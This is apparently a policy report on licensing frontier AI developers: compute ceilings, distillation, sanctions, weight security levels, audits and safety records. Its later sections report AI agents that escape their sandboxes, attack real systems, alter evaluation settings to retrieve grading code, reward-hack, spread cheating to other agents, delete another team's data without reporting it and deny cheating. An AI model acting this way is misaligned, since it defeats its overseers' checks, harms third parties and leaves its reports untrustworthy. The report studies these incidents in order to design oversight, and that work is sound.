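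Developers could game the measure too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it predict ordinary text worse than its real ability warranted. Comparisons between companies also need care, because models read text in fragments called tokens and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. Measuring the loss per character on a common text would remove that distortion.

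Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would do some good as part of a wider scheme. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The sensible ceiling for a first tier is a set of limits on compute, loss and tested ability, with training stopping as soon as the model reaches any of them. The compute limit is the only one that inspectors can apply before a run starts.

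### Uses, access, sales and duration

The licence should let its holder do research and sell ordinary services, but not use its model to design a stronger one without permission. Otherwise a licensee could obey the ceiling on its first model, then use that model to find algorithms that make the ceiling ineffective. The licence should also forbid publishing the weights. Smith (2024) observes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that once a developer uploads a model in full, anyone can download or modify it, so withdrawing the licence later would achieve nothing.

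Under Forethought's draft, countries in good standing could buy access to some of the project's models through an API, which returns answers without handing over the weights. Licensees would want at least this access, for example to compare their safety tests with the project's. The danger is distillation, in which a licensee trains its own model on the project's answers. In an early example that Ho describes, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A licensee that could distil freely might close a tenfold gap almost immediately. The licence could allow queries for testing, cap their number and forbid training on the answers. An unusual volume of queries would show up in access logs, but what a licensee later did with answers from a legitimate test would not.

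A licence to train a model need not include permission to sell it. The licensing body could approve a model for internal use first, then for a limited number of customers, and then for general sale, with new tests before each step. Requiring a two-thirds vote for every licensee's product instead, as Forethought's draft does for deploying the project's own models, would be slow and would let the project's owners block competitors' products.

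How long a licence lasts should depend on how fast the technology changes. Approval for a training run could lapse when the run ends, while the licence might last two years, with the ceiling reviewed every six months. Two years is long enough to justify hiring staff and renting chips. But at *r* = 10, the compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in that time, so renewal should require a fresh assessment. A licence that expires unless the licensing body renews it also makes it harder for the first entrants to keep their privilege by default.

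### The data centre, the run, the deployment or the company

Smith describes how a government could license different stages of development. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres it rents to OpenAI, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer that model to customers. Alternatively, a single licence could cover the whole process, or a deployment licence could depend on how the developer had trained the model.

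Licensing the data centre gives inspectors a physical site and a host that can cut off the power. But the host may know little about what a developer is training there, and the developer might spread one run over several sites. Licensing each training run regulates the developer directly and lets the licensing body stop a dangerous run early. It also requires a definition of a new model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider hard to write because developers constantly adapt and combine old ones. Licensing only deployment comes too late for some risks, because someone could steal the model before it was sold, or its developer could use it privately, for instance to trade on financial markets.

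Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than individual models. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in the firm's own processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, what a drug manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug riskier. Rules for the company can cover matters unrelated to any particular model, such as how the company guards a valuable algorithm or screens employees for saboteurs. They can also cover many small models that work together but would each fall below a compute threshold.

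This approach suits a first tier better than a whole industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the law cover companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, but admit that this rule would miss dangerous models from smaller firms. A first tier doesn't need such a rule, because the licensing body already knows the few companies it has admitted and the general ban covers everyone else. The licensing body would still have to stop a licensee from moving work into an unlicensed subsidiary. Banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easier to spot in a field with so few firms.

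The best combination is a licence covering the company and its affiliates, plus separate approval for each data centre, each training run above the lower line and each stage of deployment. With a company licence alone, the only remedy for one bad training run might be to close the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is compatible with this combination, because they would keep some rules about models within a wider set of duties on the company.

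### What supervisors could detect

Compute reporting is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a licensee declares 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, for a total of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the licensee cannot account for a tenth of the chips' time, it could have hidden a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the training compute Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B. As algorithms improve, an equally dangerous run would need less compute, so supervisors would have to account for a larger share of the chips' time to rule one out.

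A licensee's report is only as reliable as the list of chips it is based on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. These measures could start immediately, but they would not reveal chips that the licensee had never declared. Scher and Thiergart would therefore also track chips from the factory, which they think is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres. *The Closing Window* warns that states might keep chips in military sites and refuse to admit inspectors.

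Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Inspectors can check this by rerunning parts of some declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and seeing whether the results match. This can expose a false record, but the data centre must be secure enough to protect the licensee's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Power consumption is a poor guide on its own, but it is more useful if inspectors can see the licensee's code for a time. Most of the technical methods Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research, so the first licences would have to depend on inspectors with generous access. A company that has asked for a licence has more reason to grant that access than a state trying to hide a weapons programme.

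During training, auditors test the model itself. Smith would require these tests at regular intervals, with more before and after release. Testing during training can catch a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, in time to stop the run, but it cannot show that a model lacks an ability nobody thought to test. Smith notes that even leading developers discover new capabilities after release. Auditors also need proof that the model they test is the one the licensee will use. Secure hardware could confirm that the code and weights are the same, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

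Incident reports cover failures that tests missed, but only if the licensee notices and decides to report them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. Licensees would have the same reason not to look for incidents if every report put their licence at risk. The licensing body should therefore punish concealment more severely than an honest report of the same failure, and protect employees who report on their own. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for verifying a wide range of claims, including some about training practices that counting chips could not settle.

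### From a warning to withdrawal

The sanctions in Forethought's draft apply to countries. A country that loses its good standing loses its share of the profits, its access to the models, and its place in all AI-related trade. Members would hesitate to impose these sanctions over one laboratory's false report, because doing so would punish an entire economy. A licensing body needs smaller penalties that apply only to the licensee.

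The licensing authority could respond to a minor breach by ordering the licensee to correct the fault and inspecting it more often at the licensee's expense. For a more serious breach, it could lower the licensee's ceiling, block deliveries of new chips or halt a training run. It could go further and stop all large-scale training while letting the licensee continue to serve customers. Scher and Thiergart describe doing this by limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could keep fast links to one another but have very slow links to the outside, enough to send text answers but too slow to take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. The authority would withdraw the licence only for deliberate evasion, a serious theft that the licensee had concealed, or repeated failure to obey the lesser orders.

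Taking back the weights is the hardest part of a withdrawal. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Nobody can prove that a former licensee has deleted every copy, even if it has. The licence must therefore control the weights from the start, for instance by keeping them in monitored data centres. For the project's own models, Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the members agree. A similar arrangement for licensees might prevent later use of a stored copy, but would not recover a copy already decrypted and stolen.

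The chips are easier to deal with. If the licensee rents them, the licensing body can order the host to end the contract and give the capacity to someone else. If the licensee owns them, inspectors could supervise their sale or, as a last resort, disconnect them and check that they stay off. The company would still have its staff and methods, which is another reason to extend the withdrawal to affiliates and any new company under the same control.

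A licence may never be withdrawn because too many customers depend on the licensee's system. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. If it stopped suddenly, hospitals or payment firms might suffer more immediate harm than the licensee's breach had caused. *The Closing Window* lists society's dependence on AI among the changes that are difficult to reverse. Before it begins general sales, each licensee should therefore have a tested plan for moving its customers to another supplier or letting a supervised operator run the existing model for a few months. With only three or four licensees, the others might not have enough spare capacity for these customers, so the project may have to be the supplier of last resort.

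Voting rules could also protect a licensee from losing its licence. Under Forethought's draft, a simple majority could approve a training run, but enforcement would need two-thirds of the votes. If withdrawing an approval counts as enforcement, the United States, with 52 per cent, could approve an American licensee alone, and the other members could not withdraw the approval without American votes. A safer rule would let the licensing body suspend a licence on its own authority, with a vote needed to restore it.

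A state-owned licensee is harder still to close. A fine only moves public money, and the government that must shut the data centre also owns it. That government could declare the site a military secret, expel the inspectors and keep the weights. The licensing body would then have to act against the state itself by restricting its chip supplies and trade, the sanctions that members are least willing to use. One precaution is to put the licensee's chips in another member's territory, where the host can switch them off. Forethought proposes a version of this for the project, with half its computing power outside the United States and kill switches held by all the founding members. If a state refused such terms for its own laboratory, the licensing body would have good reason to refuse the licence.

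## Testing an applicant's security

A licensing body can correct most misjudgements about an applicant after granting the licence, but it cannot undo a theft of model weights. Thieves need little more than chips to run a stolen model, because they may be able to infer its architecture from the weights, as the research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that they can make a copy that has none of the developer's restrictions.

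One theft could also end the staged opening for everyone. If the thief published a near-frontier model, the licensing body would no longer control which developers came next or what they had to prove. Security should therefore be the first criterion, and a good record on the others should not make up for failing it.

Publicly known losses are a poor guide to the danger. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

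### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each of its security levels (SL) describes a system that should withstand the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
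| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four layers |
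| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of those below it, but implementing all of a level's measures does not guarantee the security it aims for. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, software flaws and armed break-ins, and a strong defence against one doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. Eight of them are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company used to fending off criminals may never have considered them. The experts largely agreed on the lowest two levels but disagreed deeply about the highest two. Some thought that SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

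In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The latest attempt to specify it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), comes from a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The draft standard puts the weights in enclaves, each within a single building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Large amounts of data must be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

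The draft covers training and internal use, but not sales to the public. RAND also wanted more research on how to serve customers at SL5. For now, a licence that required SL5 would in effect allow only research.

### What developers reach in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which may be generous. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes defences against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. They include limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to the weights, and a list of the programs that staff computers may run. But the company expressly excludes state attackers and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short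 of SL3 on this point, even though the list of permitted programs is an SL4 measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, relays the company's view that no frontier developer can yet withstand state attackers with novel methods.

Suppliers are another weak point. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could access one of the company's most capable models for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

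Developers are working on stronger defences. Anthropic said in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, though they lacked matching physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to finish broadly hardening its systems by July 2027. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

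### Which level a licence should demand

The argument for demanding SL5 from the start is that a state might try to steal the model. During the exclusive phase, a state outside the agreement, or a member secretly cheating, could not openly train or buy anything comparable, so theft would be its best option. A slightly lower ceiling would not deter it, as long as the licensee's model was better than its own. On this view, the licensing body should identify the strongest likely attacker and require a defence against it, whatever the size of the model.

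But nobody would have qualified for a license under that rule in 2026. A requirement that rises with the ceiling would let developers begin with models whose theft would do less harm. It also resembles the companies' own safety policies, which require stronger protection for more capable models. However, a licensee could not wait until it needed the stronger protection to add much of it, because secure buildings and chips with the right features take years to plan. If its models improved faster than its security, it would soon ask for an exemption.

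AI is also making weaker attackers stronger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) finds that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between individuals and state-backed operations. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A licence should therefore name the attacker a licensee must withstand, and the licensing body should revise the list of measures whenever it reviews the ceiling.

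The most workable rule is to require SL4 for any near-frontier model and raise a licensee's ceiling only after it proves that it can protect a stronger model. A licensee would need SL5 before training a model that could automate much of AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for that use. An SL4 minimum already has some support. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a similar minimum for the riskiest models that companies use internally. Since the leading companies were at about SL3 in 2026, the licensing body would have to announce the requirement years before it granted the first licence.

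### Help from the state

A rich company might reach SL4 mostly on its own, by hiring people who have defended networks against intelligence agencies. But RAND expects SL5 to require help from the national security community, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified intelligence on threats that governments have. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the US National Security Agency offer developers and data centres voluntary help with detecting threats. An essay for another think tank, IFP, calls for a national sprint to SL5.

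Such help is risky under an international licence, because an agency that helps to design a licensee's defences also learns how to get past them, and the sponsoring state may want the weights for itself. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker in its security levels, but warns that security will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. The other members should therefore treat the sponsoring state as a possible thief. They could let its agencies advise on the design, send their own experts to check the result, and give another member one of the keys needed to decrypt the weights.

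The project could also share its own security design with the licensees. This would help applicants from countries without strong agencies, but it would give every site the same weaknesses.

### The tests, from documents to a trial

The licensing body should begin with the cheapest test, a review of documents. The applicant would list every copy of its weights, everyone who could reach them (including suppliers' staff), its defence against each of the 38 attack routes RAND identified, and its past incidents. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would make audits of information security, models and governance compulsory. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. Reviewers would need the full documents, because companies remove details that might help attackers from public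 versions. The public version of Anthropic's August report, for example, redacts caveats on six of its ten main controls.

Good documents show that an applicant understands its risks and has no obvious gap in its plans, but they don't show that its defences are switched on. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's policy, for example, would not have discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological misuse did not block anything in the traffic from its human-feedback vendors. That traffic amounted to some 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught.

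Inspectors would then compare the documents with the buildings and machines. They would look for forgotten copies of the weights, try doors and alarms, and measure how fast data can leave. If the weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out one megabit a second, copying them out would take about three months, which gives the licensee time to notice. The same connection could carry about 600 text answers at once, at 200 characters a second each. A commercial service a thousand times larger would need a faster connection, through which the weights could be copied in a little over two hours. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some thinking them very useful and compatible with normal work and others thinking them ineffective and harmful to it. An inspection can establish the limit only for the day of the visit, and it will not reveal a software flaw that nobody has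 discovered.

Attack exercises are meant to find such flaws. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the designs and code, and permission to act as an insider. For SL4, the team should also have experience with intelligence agencies and make real attempts to extract the weights. Even small efforts can be productive. One employee of METR, an independent evaluation group, found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI.

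If the team gets the weights out, the applicant has failed, but an unsuccessful attempt is weaker evidence that the applicant is secure. Ten independent exercises without a success are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a 26 per cent chance that the next one will succeed. That figure applies only to attackers as good as the testers. Twenty people working for three months put in five person-years, whereas the attacker in the SL5 draft, with 1,000 people for perhaps three years, would put in 3,000. Exercises can support a claim to SL3 and to some extent SL4, but a claim to SL5 has to rest mainly on the design.

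Vetting insiders addresses bribery, blackmail and spies who apply for jobs. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five vetting tiers, from basic checks at the bottom to interviews with the employee and referees at the top. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not go in alone. Giving fewer people access reduces the vetting needed, but RAND's experts disagreed about how small the group should be. Some insisted on a few dozen people at most, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

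A clean background check shows that investigators found no reason for concern at the time. An employee could fall into debt or be threatened a year later, so monitoring has to continue. A government clearance goes deeper, but it mainly tests loyalty to the government that grants it, so it does little to reassure other members if that government wants the weights. Locks also can't protect the research methods that staff know, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to lose such methods. A thief who had only the methods would still need the chips for a large training run, which the general ban is meant to deny. The weights therefore deserve the strictest protection.

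The last test would be a trial period of perhaps six months, in which the applicant runs its whole system with an older, weaker model or a decoy file of the same size. Outside teams would try to steal it, and inspectors would see whether alarms sounded, whether staff responded, and whether employees could do their jobs under the rules or had started to work around them. The trial would be a poor test against a patient attacker, who would have no reason to reveal the way in by stealing a weak model. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone finds them. An intruder could enter during the trial and wait for the real weights, so the licensee should search its systems thoroughly, or rebuild them, before loading a near-frontier model.

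### Distillation

Customers could still distill a licensee's model even if the licensee had passed all these tests. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against Chinese laboratories including DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

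Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official said the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A licensing body should not disqualify an applicant only because a rival's government has accused it. It could ask for the access logs behind the accusation and judge them itself.

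Anthropic tries to stop people from using its model's transcripts to train other models, but its August report calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. According to the commentary on the report, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if somebody collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and uses them to make a model measurably better at high-risk tasks. To prevent this, it shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and rewrites some of the text between the model's actions. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, they improved clearly less at programming and cyberattack, but the results in biology were mixed.

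Limits on each account would not stop someone from collecting 10,000 transcripts, because 100 accounts could collect 100 each. The price would not deter anyone either, because at 20,000 tokens per transcript and $10 per million tokens, the full set would cost only $2,000. The licensing body could test the defences by giving an outside team a budget and ordinary customer accounts, then measuring how much the team could improve a weaker model with the transcripts it collected. If the result is poor, the licensing body could still grant a licence to train but should delay permission to sell.

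### The developer's own agents

Security systems must also contain the AI itself. Developers increasingly use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with access to computers and tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), describes a further breach on 19 July. Five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on the company's research computers,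 changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluation records and found similar incidents dating back to April, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. In one of them, the model correctly reasoned that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. This complicates the trial period, because agents that treat a trial as unreal may behave differently once the real work starts.

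None of these accounts reports an agent copying its own weights to an outside system, but agents that can break into another company's systems might be able to do so. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model as an insider threat and expect the defences against states to cover much of the danger, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. An applicant that met the whole draft would therefore still need a separate test for this threat. Outside examiners could run the applicant's strongest agents, with their safeguards removed, in a copy of its network that has no connection to real targets. They could then record whether the agents left their assigned area and how soon anyone noticed.

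The examiners would need to run each test many times. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards off and internet access allowed. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real targets. If an applicant's agents misbehaved at that rate, about 8 per cent, a test of 20 runs would have an 18 per cent chance of detecting no misbehaviour.

How quickly a developer detects incidents matters as much as what share it detects. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, which is far too long for a licensee that holds a near-frontier model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and extended monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. A licence could require both measures before any incident,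 with monitoring of every agent that can reach the weights or the systems around them and an automatic pause when an agent leaves its permitted area.

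## Judging an applicant's safety record and governance

A developer could pass every security test and still train a dangerous model or misuse a safe one. The licensing body would therefore also have to judge how carefully an applicant builds its models and who controls the applicant. It would have little evidence, because any frontier training an applicant had done would date from before the ban, and a laboratory founded after the ban would have done none.

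A developer's safety record goes out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades leading developers on safety about twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. After five years of a monopoly, grades from before it would describe earlier models and perhaps earlier managers.

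### Substitutes for a frontier record

Developers could keep training models below the unlicensed limit during the exclusive phase, so the licensing body would have plenty of evidence about those models. It could check whether an applicant tested its models before release, reported failures and obeyed the ban. These habits probably carry over to larger models, but the models' behaviour may not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Newer models can also behave worse than older ones from the same company. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, so a judgement of OpenAI based on those two earlier models would have been too optimistic.

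An applicant could also second staff to the project for a year or two. The staff would learn how to train and monitor frontier models, and the project could report on how they worked. But a good report on the staff would not show that their employer is careful. Secondment would also conflict with the non-compete clauses in Hausenloy and colleagues' design, unless the project waived them. And the licensing body could not rely on the project's references alone, because the project would be judging the staff of a future competitor.

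In a supervised trial run, the applicant would train a model at the lower end of the licensed range, perhaps with a tenth of the compute its licence would allow. Inspectors would watch, and could plant faults such as a broken filter or a corrupted reward signal to see whether the staff noticed and stopped the run. No other substitute shows the whole organisation doing the work a licence would permit.

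Even so, a trial could miss problems that appear only when many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. When agents could not see teammates' work, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Inspectors should therefore run agents in groups as large as the licensee plans to use, and plant one cheat to see whether it spreads.

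The remaining substitute is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's August report is a good current example. It makes eight numbered claims about the danger that a model might work against people's interests. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support this claim: the company's experience with its earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and tests of the finished models.

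A barred applicant could not make the argument from earlier models, at least not for models of similar size. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of hidden misalignment start out even and that each of the four arguments independently divides them by five. All four would reduce the probability to about 0.16 per cent, but without the argument from earlier models it would be about 0.8 per cent. The last two arguments also need a model that does not exist when the developer applies, so the applicant would have to write its case in stages, with a plan before training, a revision during training and a full version before anyone used the model.

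Judging a safety case would be hard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. A safety case is still worth demanding because it shows the applicant's reasoning. The trial run should count for more, and the safety case should specify in advance which results would end the trial.

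### What current measures show

Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index*, using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, came mainly from public documents, supplemented by a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domains. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. Companies did worst in existential safety, where none scored above a D+. This domain covers plans and research for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities.

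The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how models behave, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a forbidden boundary. One agent, which had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

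The table's rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

| Developer | Safety index score | Index grade for governance | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
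| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light, gave no score, and was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

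This finding matters for a near-frontier licence because a model's limited ability becomes less reassuring each time the licensing body raises the ceiling. The project could supply part of the missing evidence, since it would have studied models above the ceiling and would know roughly what a model of that strength can do. It could not vouch for the applicant's training methods and safeguards, so the applicant's case should concentrate on those.

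### Why the measures disagree

Anthropic leads the index while OpenAI leads the tracker, and both results could be right. The index mostly covers what a company publishes, promises and organises, which may not match how often its agents cheat. Google DeepMind is third in the index, yet one of its models has the highest cheating rate in the table, nearly eight times that of another, Gemini 4 Neon. A licensing body would learn little from a single rate for each developer and should test the model the applicant intends to use.

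The measures also cover different dates and tasks. Evidence collection for the index ended in June, before the releases of GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. AISI tested an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, on simulated cyberattacks rather than ordinary tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in November does not contradict AISI's finding. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in an earlier AISI test, all five frontier models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most did not admit it when asked.

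The ranking also depends on how the domains are weighted. In the index's current harms domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C− and Meta gets a D−, although Meta is well ahead of both overall. Averaging also lets good disclosure make up for poor plans, as Anthropic's B+ for information sharing does for its D+ for existential safety.

An evaluator's access to a company's private information may matter most. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims or assess what they spend on protecting model weights. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But private access helps other people only if the evaluator can publish what it finds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent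 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from other AI developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A licensing body can use published rankings to decide which questions to ask an applicant, but they cannot replace its own tests, run with access to everything the company knows. Evaluators could give the licensing body their full evidence and publish a version without trade secrets.

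### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an applicant's model completes *n* independent trials without an incident. If the true incident rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent, or about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 300 clean trials, inspectors can rule out only rates above about 1 per cent. At that rate, a licensee whose agents carried out a million tasks a month could have 10,000 incidents a month.

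Repeating a test does not necessarily add independent trials, because an agent that behaves well in a scenario once may do so every time for the same reason. If 25 scenarios run five times each count as only 25 independent trials, not 125, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 11 per cent. Trials on small models provide even less evidence, because they test a different system from the one the applicant would train under the licence.

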